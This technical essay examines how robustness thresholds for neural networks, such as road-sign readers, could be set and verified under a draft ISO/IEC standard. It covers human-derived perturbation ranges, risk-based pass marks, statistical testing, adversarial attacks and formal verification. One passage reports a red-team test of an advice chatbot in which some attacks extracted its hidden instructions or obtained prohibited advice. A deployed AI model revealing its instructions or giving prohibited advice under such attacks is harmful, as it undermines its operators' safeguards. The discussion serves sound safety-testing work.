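For frost the point was 0.84, so the requirement covers all frost up to 0.84. For random colour changes it was only 0.48. Within the range, the machine's accuracy must be no lower than on unaltered pictures, which is a strict requirement and a separate choice from the range. None of the 13 networks tested met the requirement with 95% confidence, though some came close. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 99.1% under frost. On a second set of smaller, blurrier pictures, one network's accuracy fell by eight percentage points when the contrast changed.

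The ranges hardly changed when the researchers used only 60% of their pictures, but they do not apply to other kinds of picture. On the smaller pictures, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. The task also matters, since it is easier to spot a car than to tell a 30 from an 80 on a road sign. A standard could therefore prescribe the experiment more easily than the resulting number. It would have to specify the number of participants, because a small study may miss a real drop in human accuracy and set the range too wide. It would also have to specify the viewing time, because a driver usually has longer than a fifth of a second to read a sign.

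In the follow-up study *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, an overlapping team (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) collected answers from 7,718 people on 14 corruptions. For the nine that also appear in ImageNet-C, that benchmark's five fixed severity levels covered only 33% to 59% of the range from no visible loss to complete loss. For one common type of noise, the levels included almost no mild cases. Testing the whole range changed the ranking of some networks.

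Shen and colleagues also found a way to run fewer human experiments. People coped about equally well with four types of noise, and about equally well with five types of blur, so one experiment might set the range for a whole group. The networks reacted differently to different types of noise, so a tester would still have to test them on each type.

The weak point of both studies is the image-quality metric, which works for changes such as noise and blur but not for geometric ones, such as a tilted sign. Other metrics may not solve this problem. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) compared several, and none matched human responses to shifts, rotations and colour changes.

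*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) grades each distortion directly by how much it lowers people's accuracy, without using such a metric. Of 65 combinations of distortion and strength, seven did not significantly affect people's accuracy, and 11 reduced it to the level of guessing. There seems to be little reason for a requirement to include those 11. The study was meant to compare human and machine errors and had only four participants per condition, so a standard would need larger experiments, but the same scale would be suitable.

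Human perception is a sensible reference when the machine takes over something people do by looking or listening. It also works for text, because a reader can judge whether a typing error has changed the meaning. It offers little for credit scoring, because nobody can see whether an applicant whose income is 2% higher is still "the same" applicant. The range of disturbances then has to come from another source, such as the known error rate of the income data. Where people perform badly, as drivers do in fog, their limits may also be too low a bar for a machine.

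### Combinations and surprises

The draft of Part 3 requires tests of meaningful combinations of disturbances as well as single ones, since a system can pass in rain and in low sun separately but fail when they occur together.

Testing every combination quickly becomes a lot of work. Arif and colleagues used four types of disturbance with six levels each, counting "none" as a level, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. A fifth type would bring the total to 7,776. Many combinations are useless as tests because the input no longer resembles the original. The researchers therefore wrote a program to search for the combinations that do the most damage for a given loss of resemblance. The program had to test between 36% and 89% of all combinations to find them, depending on the task and the measure of resemblance, so at the upper end it skipped only 11%. These combinations included single disturbances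 as well as mixtures of two, three and four, so a tester could not have found them by always adding more disturbances.

Another approach is to follow what happens to inputs in practice. Images on the internet pass from platform to platform, and each platform may compress or resize them again. *GlobalForge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, includes a test that imitates this with chains of one to five operations, drawn at random from a list of seven with repeats allowed. The chains are a sample of realistic histories and are not meant to be complete.

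Combined disturbances are worse than single ones for some types but not others. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) found that networks were about as robust to mixtures of pixel changes measured in different ways as to an attacker who picks the worst single type for each picture. Mixing pixel changes with small rotations and shifts made a stronger attack than using either type alone. A standard could reasonably call for combination tests mainly where the disturbances work in different ways or occur together in use.

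No list of test disturbances will include every one a system could meet. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found that the defences of the time provided little robustness against attacks that were not used in their training. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), which compared 32 attacks of five types, found that protecting a network against one type can make it more vulnerable to another. It recommends testing several types at several sizes, and *MultiRobustBench* (2023) ranks defences on such a mixture.

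Another weakness of a published list is that providers will train on it. When Shen and colleagues retrained two networks on their own corruptions, accuracy under those corruptions rose. This is welcome if the list matches the conditions of use, but the score then becomes a weaker guide to performance under disturbances that are not on the list. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage researchers from training on the corruptions in ImageNet-C for this reason. A regulator could hardly forbid a car maker to train its system on rain, but it could have the tester add some disturbances that the provider has not seen and report those results separately.

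### Use case, data and model

Tamponi and colleagues argue that the relevant perturbations depend on the use case, the type of data and the model, and that no universal list can exist. The use case includes the task and the conditions of use. A system that reads body scans, for example, may have to cope with different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses. The type of data matters because images suffer from noise and blur, while text has typing errors, substituted words and changes of style. The model matters because different designs have different weaknesses. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, improves accuracy but makes some networks easier to attack.

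Tamponi and colleagues cite two medical studies as evidence, one on kidney cancer and one on tuberculosis. They explain that the kidney cancer team chose adversarial attacks because someone could plausibly manipulate digital tissue slides. The tuberculosis team instead tested for a change in the data because it expected its system to be used on new patient populations.

The two cases are weak evidence that the context dictated the choice of disturbances. The kidney cancer network also faced a change of source, because its training slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas and its test slides from Aachen. If someone might tamper with a tissue slide, someone might also tamper with an X-ray. A standard for medical imaging could sensibly require both teams to run both tests. The three factors narrow the list of disturbances, but a provider could still pick the ones its system handles best.

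The model should probably have less influence on the choice of disturbances than the other two factors. It matters for attacks, because an attacker will look for that design's weaknesses, and it affects how the tester searches for failures. But the rain on a German road is the same whichever network is in the car. If providers could remove rain from the perturbation set because of the model they chose, a provider whose model fails in the rain would have an easier test than one whose model copes with it.

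## Deriving the pass mark

After a committee decides how much rain, glare and sticker coverage the sign reader must withstand, it still has to decide how well the system must read signs under those conditions. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 leaves this pass mark to the provider. Someone has to choose what kind of limit the pass mark is before choosing its value.

### Four kinds of limit

- A *minimum score* under perturbation, such as 94% of signs read correctly in the rain.
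- A *maximum drop*, such as three percentage points lost when it starts to rain.
- A *maximum probability of failure*, such as one misreading per 10,000 signs. This is the minimum score turned round, since 94% right means 6% wrong, but it suits rare failures better and fits directly into a risk calculation.
- *Parity*, which means doing at least as well as a human driver, or as the system being replaced, in the same rain.

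A minimum score sets how well the system must perform in the rain, which is what matters to someone driving in it. But 94% on large, clean signs is a weaker result than 94% on small, dirty ones, so the score means little unless the reader knows the test set. A drop in score depends less on the test set because the tester uses the same signs before and after the disturbance.

Setting the pass mark by parity means choosing a comparison instead of a number. The requirement that Hu and colleagues propose is a drop limit of zero rather than parity with people, because it uses human results only to set the range of disturbances. A network that recognised 60% of cars would pass if it still recognised 60% in the frost. Parity with people would require comparing the network's score with the human score in the same conditions. Parity with an earlier system is easier to check, but a new sign reader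 could match the old one's 94% while misreading signs that the old one got right.

### A smaller drop can mean a worse system

Suppose the limit is a drop of three points and two models take the test:

| | Normal conditions | In the rain | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 78% | 2 points | Pass |
| Model B | 95% | 90% | 5 points | Fail |

Out of 1,000 signs in the rain, model A misreads 220 and model B misreads 100. Model B is better in both conditions but fails because its score drops more. It also does worse when the drop is expressed as a proportion, keeping 94.7% of its score while model A keeps 97.5%. Model B's errors double in the rain, while model A's rise by 10%.

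This also happens with real networks. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained a network on photographs with TRADES, a method with an adjustable weight on keeping the output stable. At a weight of 3, accuracy fell from 90.75% to 82.28% under attack, a drop of 8.5 points. At a weight of 6, it fell from 88.92% to 82.13%, a drop of 6.8 points. Limiting the drop to seven points would pass only the network with the higher weight, which is less accurate both with and without an attack, although the difference under attack is only 0.15 points.

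Adding a minimum for normal conditions only partly fixes this. If a system must score at least 95% in normal conditions and lose at most three points in the rain, one that drops from 95% to 92% passes, but one that drops from 99% to 95% fails. Both would pass with two minimum scores instead, 95% in normal conditions and 92% in the rain.

The drop is still worth reporting, because a driver who has watched the system read 99% of signs all summer may not be ready for it to read only 90% in November.

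### From tolerable harm to a permitted error rate

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that the two minimum scores must come from the risk analysis for the particular use. In classical engineering, they write, the likelihood of a fault is usually a given, but the developer of a trained model has to set a target for it, which is the pass mark. They call setting this target "a most delicate task" because it involves safety and ethics.

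For the sign reader, the calculation could go as follows (all values are invented):

| Step | Assumption | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tolerable harm | One serious crash per billion km because of signs misread in rain, glare or with stickers | 10⁻⁹ per km |
| 2. Exposure | One speed-limit sign every 2 km, a tenth of them in these conditions | 0.05 per km |
| 3. Dangerous errors | One misreading in five gives a speed that is dangerously high | 0.2 |
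| 4. Safeguards | A digital map catches 90% of these errors and the driver notices 90% of the rest | 0.01 get through |
| 5. Consequences | One in 1,000 of the errors that get through ends in a serious crash | 0.001 |

If the system misreads a share *e* of the signs in these conditions, the expected number of serious crashes per kilometre is

**e × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.001 = e × 10⁻⁷**

This must not exceed 10⁻⁹, so *e* can be at most 1%, and the minimum score is 99%. The 6% limit used earlier for the sign reader would allow six serious crashes per billion kilometres.

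Step 1 is a value judgement that no test can settle. It also takes a value judgement to decide how much of the car's total risk to allot to misread signs in bad conditions, rather than to its brakes or to misreadings in sunshine. Step 3 is partly a value judgement, because someone has to decide how much excess speed is dangerous.

The provider can estimate exposure to rain from maps and weather records. No such records exist for malicious stickers, and their number may well depend on whether they work.

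The figures for steps 4 and 5 are rarely known, and the result is sensitive to them. Heavy rain that hides the sign from the camera may hide it from the driver too. If the driver notices only half of the errors that the map misses, 5% of all errors get through instead of 1%, and the permitted error rate falls from 1% to 0.2%.

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) carry out such a calculation for a real component, a detector that finds other cars from laser scans. They divide the tolerable crash probability among hazards. For each hazard, they multiply three quantities: how often the situation arises, how likely the detector is to make the dangerous errors in it, and how likely those errors are to cause a crash. They suggest estimating the last quantity by inserting errors into simulated drives and counting the crashes.

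The example is a stopped car ahead. The tracking software drops an object after the detector has missed it in nine frames in a row. Another five frames without braking, about half a second, can make a crash unavoidable. A dangerous failure therefore takes at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 during the approach. In uncrowded scenes the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of frames, or 6.7% after an allowance for sampling error. At the higher rate, if misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is 1.15 × 10⁻⁵, or about one approach in 87,000. A system can therefore fail far less often than its detector, even if the detector misses the car in one frame out of 15.

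Salay and colleagues warn that misses are not always independent. A detector that misses an unusually shaped car once will probably keep missing it. In the extreme case, the detector misses the same 6.7% of cars in every frame and no others. The test result per frame would be the same, but the detector would fail on 6.7% of approaches, nearly 6,000 times as many as if misses were independent.

The same problem affects the sign reader's 1%, which is a rate per sign. Suppose the system photographs each sign five times and takes the majority reading. If rain spoils each picture independently, the system can misread about 10.5% of pictures before it misreads 1% of signs. A sticker looks much the same in all five pictures, so for stickers the limit per picture stays close to 1%. A standard has to state whether its limit applies to pictures or to signs.

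The units of the final figure also matter. Salay and colleagues arrive at an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame for this hazard. The detector processes ten frames a second, so at the example's speed of 40 km/h, the bound comes to one crash per 5,000 km. It rests on cautious assumptions, such as a stopped car at every junction. Nearly nine-tenths of it comes from crowded scenes. The detector missed slightly fewer cars in those scenes, but the researchers had only 67 frames to test it on, so they had to allow for a much higher miss rate. They leave the acceptable level to the safety analysis of the whole car.

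### The Governance-as-Code formula

Many providers will not have the figures for such a calculation. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose a formula that uses the provider's own documents instead:

**τ_deploy = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ)**

Here τ_deploy is the lowest pass rate at which the provider may release the system. The baseline is the robustness the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and δ is the largest drop from that baseline it declares tolerable. The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. A program checks that the measured pass rate is at least τ_deploy and that τ_deploy is no lower than the floor. It also records the baseline, δ and the floor with their sources.

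With a floor of 85% and a tolerated loss of three points, the formula gives:

| Claimed baseline | Baseline minus 3 | Required pass rate | A system that measures 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 92% | Fails |
| 87% | 84% | 85% | Passes |
| 80% | 77% | 85% | Passes |

The same product passes or fails depending on what its provider claimed. Holding providers to their claims is reasonable, and buyers may prefer one that promises 95%, but a provider that cares mainly about passing has an incentive to claim as little as possible. Performance can also decline across releases. If each version's result becomes the next version's baseline, a system that starts at 95% can slip to 92%, 89% and 86% without failing. Keeping the original claim as the baseline would prevent this.

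The floor is therefore the part that protects the public, and it is the least defined. Paul and Nandy suggest HELM, a benchmark for language models, as a possible source for it, but a benchmark does not set a pass mark. If the floor is the best score on the benchmark, almost everyone fails, and if it is the median, about half do. The check that τ_deploy is no lower than the floor can only catch a provider that has not used the formula, because the formula already takes the larger of the floor and another number.

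Paul and Nandy apply the formula to a chatbot for regulated advice. Of 200 attacks, 23% extracted its hidden instructions and 8% obtained prohibited advice. They write that both rates "exceeded" τ_deploy, but τ_deploy is a minimum pass rate, so they presumably mean that the pass rates of 77% and 92% were too low. That would put the threshold above 92%. They give neither its value nor the formula's three inputs. The company had done no adversarial testing before, so it is unclear what baseline it could have claimed.

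They acknowledge that the floor and the tolerated loss rest on expert judgement, and they aim to make that judgement visible so that an assessor can contest it. The draft of Part 3 already requires a written justification. The formula improves on this by adding a minimum that no justification can lower, but it does not account for how much harm an error does. A committee could fix this by deriving the floor from risk. The floor for the sign reader would then be 99%, and the claimed baseline would matter only if the provider had promised more.

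### Does a stricter limit cost accuracy?

Making a network more robust to attack may make it worse at reading ordinary signs. This is an objection to setting every limit high, although that would be simplest.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that for some tasks this is unavoidable. Its example is a task with two classes, one strong clue and many faint ones. The strong clue is hard to alter but points to the wrong class 5% of the time. Each faint clue is nearly useless alone, but their average is right more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 faint clues, an attacker can reverse that average by shifting each of them by 0.06. A shift of that size barely changes the strong clue, whose value is either 1 or −1.

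A model can get 95% right with or without an attack by relying on the strong clue. To do better without an attack, it has to use the faint clues, which the attacker controls. Any model that gets 99% right without an attack gets at most 19% right under attack, however much data it has learned from. For this task, a standard could require 95% in both conditions, but no system could meet a requirement of 99% without an attack and 20% under attack.

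Yang and colleagues reply that classes of real pictures do not overlap as they do in the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. In four collections of images, they measured the distance between each picture and the nearest one with a different label. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the closest two training pictures from different classes differed by 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, about seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031 (8/255). For photographs of house numbers the ratio was three, after the researchers set aside three faulty pictures. If classes are more than twice the attack limit apart, a model that assigns each picture to the nearest class is always right, and no permitted attack can change its answer.

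Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict comes from current training methods. To support this, they added dropout to TRADES training, which raised accuracy on the house numbers from 91.85% to 94.10% in normal conditions and from 54.37% to 62.41% under attack. At least in that case, the network had not reached a point where improving one kind of accuracy required lowering the other.

Their proof shows that a robust and accurate model exists, but not that anyone can find it. *Nearest class* means nearest among all possible pictures, and a developer has only a sample of them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any amount of training data, there are tasks for which a perfectly robust model exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, yet every learning method averages less than 51% accuracy under attack, about as good as guessing. These tasks are also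 constructed, so the theorem does not show that the result applies to road signs.

The argument from distance has another gap. An attack of 8/255 is far too small to turn one CIFAR-10 picture into another, yet it produced the invalid pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues found. These pictures lie between classes, where the nearest label may not be the one a person would give.

Whatever the explanation, robust networks are still usually less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks trained to resist attacks with ordinary networks, matching the design where possible. On average, the robust networks' accuracy on unaltered pictures was lower by 3.5 percentage points for the mildest attack limit on CIFAR-10, 7.6 points for the usual limit, and 17.5 points on a similar collection with 100 classes. Only two robust networks were more accurate than their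 ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points. About half the comparisons used a similar design rather than the same one, and the networks date from 2024 or earlier. But in October 2026, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still described the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as hard to handle.

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness also varies. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained networks on a mixture of unaltered and attacked CIFAR-10 images, then increased the share of unaltered ones. A large network gained 0.4 points of accuracy in normal conditions and lost 1.6 under the strongest attack, whereas a smaller one improved on both. All of this evidence concerns deliberate changes to pixels, and Bunzel cautions that the results may differ for corrupted images. A strict limit for rain might reduce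 accuracy much less, or not at all.

Making a network robust to attacks can do more harm than good. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' ordinary network classified 93.8% of pictures correctly in normal conditions and none under attack, while their most robust network without dropout scored 84.5% and 48.6%. The robust network makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than about 16% of the pictures. On the larger photographs, where the robust network was only three points less accurate in normal conditions, the threshold is about 4%. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the 16% threshold falls to about 2%. Few roads have malicious stickers on that many signs, so a strict limit on errors under attack could well make a sign reader more dangerous unless the standard also sets a minimum accuracy for normal conditions.

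Some thresholds may be unattainable. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that accuracy under the usual CIFAR-10 attack would level off near 90%, no matter how large the network was. They estimated that matching human accuracy with the methods of the time would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips. Before a committee adopts a pair of minimum scores, it should check that at least one existing system meets both.

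## Showing that a threshold has been met

A threshold is only useful if a test can show whether a system meets it. The risk calculation for the sign reader allowed it to misread at most 1% of signs in rain, in glare or with stickers. To check this, a tester can sample conditions at random, search for inputs that fool the system, or try to prove that none exist. For many neural networks, even all three methods together do not establish whether the system meets the threshold.

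### How many trials a limit needs

Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 trials on average and the trials are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. Its chance of getting through n trials without failing is 0.9999ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a limit p needs enough trials to make such a lucky run at most 5% likely:

**(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p**

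| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,497 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

To pass reliably, a system must fail much less often than the limit allows. In the test of 29,956 trials, a system that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of passing, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,400 trials to give the same confidence.

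If the tester shows the sign reader 1,000 independent signs in the rain, four or fewer misreadings support an error rate below 1%, and 16 or more support a rate above 1%. With 5 to 15 misreadings, the result is inconclusive and the tester needs more signs.

ISO/IEC's draft on statistical testing has no such middle range and sets neither a sample size nor a confidence level. This gives providers of poor systems a reason to run small tests. A sign reader that misreads 2% of signs, twice the limit, has a 36% chance of reading 50 signs without a mistake, and it would then count as robust under the draft.

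### When 30,000 pictures are only 300 trials

Suppose a provider collects its 30,000 pictures on 300 drives, 100 per drive. Pictures from one drive share the same weather, road and dirty lens. If the system either succeeds on all the pictures from a drive or fails on all of them, the provider has in effect run 300 trials, and a test with no failures supports a failure-rate limit of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

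Usually the dependence is only partial. Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for this:

**effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

Here m is the number of pictures per drive and ρ is the correlation between results from the same drive. If ρ is only 0.1, the 30,000 pictures are worth about 2,750 independent ones, which supports a limit of roughly 1 in 900. Making 100 altered copies of each of 300 photographs has the same drawback.

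A test without failures also gives no information about ρ, because there are no failures to compare. The provider has to estimate ρ from an earlier version of the system or assume the worst case. The draft treats the inputs in a stability test as independent and gives no method for checking this.

### Simulating rare failures

Plain sampling would take about 30 billion trials to show that a limit of one in ten billion has been met. The draft therefore cites two studies of rare-event simulation, which concentrates on near misses.

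Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, tested multi-level splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network had 500 requirements and was known to violate 172 of them for some inputs. For eight of the 172, ten billion random samples contained no violation. Splitting found violations of all 172, and a typical run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for random sampling. For the other 328 requirements, it correctly estimated the probability of a violation as zero, but in general an estimate of zero means only that the probability is below the program's cutoff.

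Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned this kind of simulation into a pass-or-fail test:

1. The tester sets a critical probability of failure and an acceptable risk of passing a network that exceeds it. Together these determine the number of rounds.
2. The program makes a few randomly disturbed copies of a picture. Two can be enough.
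3. In each round it discards the copy that is furthest from fooling the network, and replaces it with a variant of another copy that comes closer.
4. If every copy fools the network before the rounds run out, the network fails. Otherwise it passes.

For a critical probability of one in ten billion and a 1% risk of a wrong pass, the test takes 64 rounds. Each round runs the network about 50 times, so the test needs about 3,200 runs, compared with 46 billion for plain sampling. Lowering the critical probability by a factor of 10²⁰ raises the number of rounds only to 167. The stated risk is exact only if each replacement is independent of the other copies, and the program achieves this only approximately. A later paper, *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023), makes such estimates more efficient by using information from inside the network.

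These tiny probabilities describe only random disturbances to one picture. A sign reader could have less than a one-in-ten-billion chance of misreading one photograph with added noise, and still misread the next photograph with no added noise. A claim about signs on German roads needs a sample of those signs, and the 3/p rule applies to that sample. A simulator that generated realistic signs as well as realistic noise would avoid this limitation.

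Webb and colleagues also warn that their method may not suit a system facing a capable adversary, who can choose a pattern of pixels that random noise would almost never produce.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A typical attack on a neural network calculates how the network's scores would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then shifts the pixels in the most harmful direction. The draft names two versions: the *fast gradient sign method*, which takes one large step, and *projected gradient descent*, which takes many small steps and trims any change that exceeds the limit.

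A network with two pixels is enough to show how this can go wrong. Let x₁ and x₂ be the changes an attacker makes to the pixels, in invented units. The network calculates

**h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)**

**h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)**

**lead = 7 − 2h₁ − 2h₂**

where the lead is the score for "30" minus the score for "80". The function max(0, z), called ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks. On the unaltered picture the lead is 7, so the network reads 30.

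Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by up to 2. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, both h₁ and h₂ are 2, the lead is −1 and the network reads 80. An attack that starts from the unaltered picture will probably miss this, because both sums are exactly 0 there and common software treats ReLU as flat at that point, so the attack has no direction to follow. The same happens from a quarter of all permitted starting points, where both sums are negative. From almost anywhere else, a single step is enough. Two testers could therefore disagree about whether this network is robust because their attacks started from different points.

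A successful attack disproves robustness, but Tit and colleagues point out that a failed one gives no information about it. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a better attack can only lower the estimate.

Some defences appeared to work because they made the whole network flat in this way. For example, a system could round the brightness of each pixel before reading the sign. Tiny changes then have no effect on the scores, so a standard attack gets stuck. An attacker can overcome this by ignoring the rounding when working out which way to change each pixel, then trying the altered image on the real system.

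AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, which makes it harder for developers to pass a robustness test by choosing a weak one. Some of its attacks use the network's internals and others use only its outputs, so flat regions are less of an obstacle. In a large re-test, AutoAttack gave lower robustness figures than the original publications had reported for almost every defence. RobustBench, a public ranking, applies AutoAttack to every entry with the same pictures and limits. It also excludes defences that merely stop attacks from finding a direction in which to change the picture.

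On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, a network from 2019 classifies 59.53% of pictures correctly under AutoAttack. The best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 reached 73.7%. Both figures are upper bounds, because a stronger attack could lower them. *Initial Query*, which reproduces part of the ranking, lists a network that scores 58.63% under AutoAttack and 58.50% when the tester adds one more attack. The difference is small, but developers could tune a defence specifically to AutoAttack, so the ranking's maintainers invite outsiders to design attacks for individual networks.

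The draft says only that methods such as the two it names "can be used". A provider could therefore run the one-step attack once, from the unaltered picture, and report the result. A standard could require a minimum set of attacks and a minimum number of starting points, and have an independent tester attack the most critical systems. The set of attacks would need updating more often than standards usually change. AutoAttack covers only small changes to pixels, so testing against stickers and glare would require other attacks.

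### A proof worked by hand

A proof that no attack can succeed must cover every permitted change at once. For the two-pixel network, suppose the attacker may now change each pixel by at most 1.

The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, calculates the range of each quantity in turn. Both x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, so x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, and h₁ lies between 0 and 2. h₂ also lies between 0 and 2. The lead is therefore at least 7 − 4 − 4 = −1. This bound allows a negative lead, which would mean a misreading, so the calculation has not ruled one out.

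In fact, the lead can never get that low. For h₁ to reach 2, x₂ must be 1, and for h₂ to reach 2, x₂ must be −1. The intervals ignore this conflict. There are two ways to take it into account:

- **Splitting.** If x₂ is between 0 and 1, h₁ is at most 2 but h₂ is at most 1, so the lead is at least 7 − 4 − 2 = 1. If x₂ is between −1 and 0, h₁ and h₂ swap places and the answer is again 1. The two cases cover everything, so the network always reads 30. A program repeats such splits until it has proved every case or found a counterexample, a procedure called *branch and bound*.
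- **Linear bounds.** For z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 2)/2. Applying this to both parts gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2. The x₂ terms cancel, the total is at most 3, and the lead is at least 7 − 6 = 1, without any splitting.

If the attacker may change each pixel by up to r, the same steps give:

| Method | Lowest possible lead, according to the method | Proves robustness for r below |
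|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 7 − 8r | 0.875 |
| Linear bounds, or one split | 7 − 6r | 1.17 |
| Exact calculation | 7 − 4r | 1.75 |

The last column gives the *certified radius*, the distance from the input within which the method proves the answer cannot change. A tester with only interval bounds and a good attack would learn that the network is safe below 0.875 and unsafe above 1.75, but would learn nothing about the values in between.

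A verification method is *sound* if it never certifies a network that has a failure, and *complete* if it certifies every network that has none. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete. Branch and bound can be both if given enough time, but it may need an enormous amount. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may split the problem in two, so 20 of them can produce over a million cases. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. A single decision tree is much easier to check exactly.

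### What the 2026 competition could prove

The best public evidence on the limits of these methods is an annual contest, which is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 main benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 teams and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 tasks. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 94% of the tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

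The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved that VGG16 met all 18 of its requirements, which covered changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. But each proof covers only changes around one photograph.

Proofs can cover much more when a network has few inputs. ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, uses five inputs, such as the other aircraft's position and speed. Its requirements cover whole ranges of flight situations. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 tasks with a limit of about two minutes per task. A provider of a credit-scoring network with few inputs might therefore prove a requirement for its whole domain of use, which is not feasible for a camera system.

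A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. One benchmark consists of three networks that classify German road signs. Each has fewer than two million parameters, most or all of them stored as 1 or −1 so that the network can run on cheap hardware. No tool proved that any of the 45 requirements held. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 and could not decide the other nine.

Ladner and colleagues also include a deliberately simple tool that tries a standard attack and then linear bounds, without splitting. It solved 46% of the tasks, which gives some idea of what a provider without specialists could achieve.

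A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, and the winner gave one. Most of the errors came from one tool, which had a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, made no errors, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in about two months.

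Wrong proofs are harder to catch than wrong counterexamples, since anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If a tool wrongly reports a proof, the organisers notice only when another tool finds a counterexample. On one benchmark of small image networks, a tool called ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at this type of network, but it gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The designers of this benchmark had also removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. The organisers' long-term goal is for tools to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them. A standard that accepts proofs as evidence should require proofs that can be checked this way, or at least agreement between two independent tools.

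### Neither pass nor fail

On a set of test pictures, the share with a proof is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Adding the pictures that the program could not decide gives an upper bound. The 2026 report gives both shares for networks that their developers had trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 pictures. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Network | Limit on changes | Correct, unaltered | Proved robust | Undecided | Worst-case accuracy lies between |
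|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% and 72.62% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% and 74.61% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% and 36.83% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% and 35.92% |

Both networks pass a threshold of 60% at 2/255, and both fail a threshold of 75%. With a threshold of 70%, it is unclear whether either network passes. It is also unclear which network is more robust, because the wide network's range contains the other's.

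More computing time narrows the range, but the wide network's 1,433 undecided pictures have already taken about 400 hours. The pictures are also only a sample of the domain, which adds nearly one percentage point of uncertainty to each figure even where every proof is correct.

If undecided pictures count as failures, the lower end of the range must meet the threshold, which gives providers a reason to choose networks that are easy to verify. At 8/255, that choice means lower accuracy. The networks in the table classify less than 60% of unaltered pictures correctly, while the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues classifies a larger share correctly even under attack. If undecided pictures count as passes, the upper end must meet the threshold, and a less thorough search for failures gives the provider a better result.

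For a system that could kill someone, the lower end seems right where proofs are feasible, since the public should not bear the risk of an undecided case. In other cases, a standard could accept the upper end if it also prescribes the attacks and requires the provider to report the share of undecided cases. *Randomised smoothing*, which takes a vote among the network's outputs on noisy copies of the input, can certify larger networks, but its certificates hold only with high probability.

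### Proofs on paper and chips in cars

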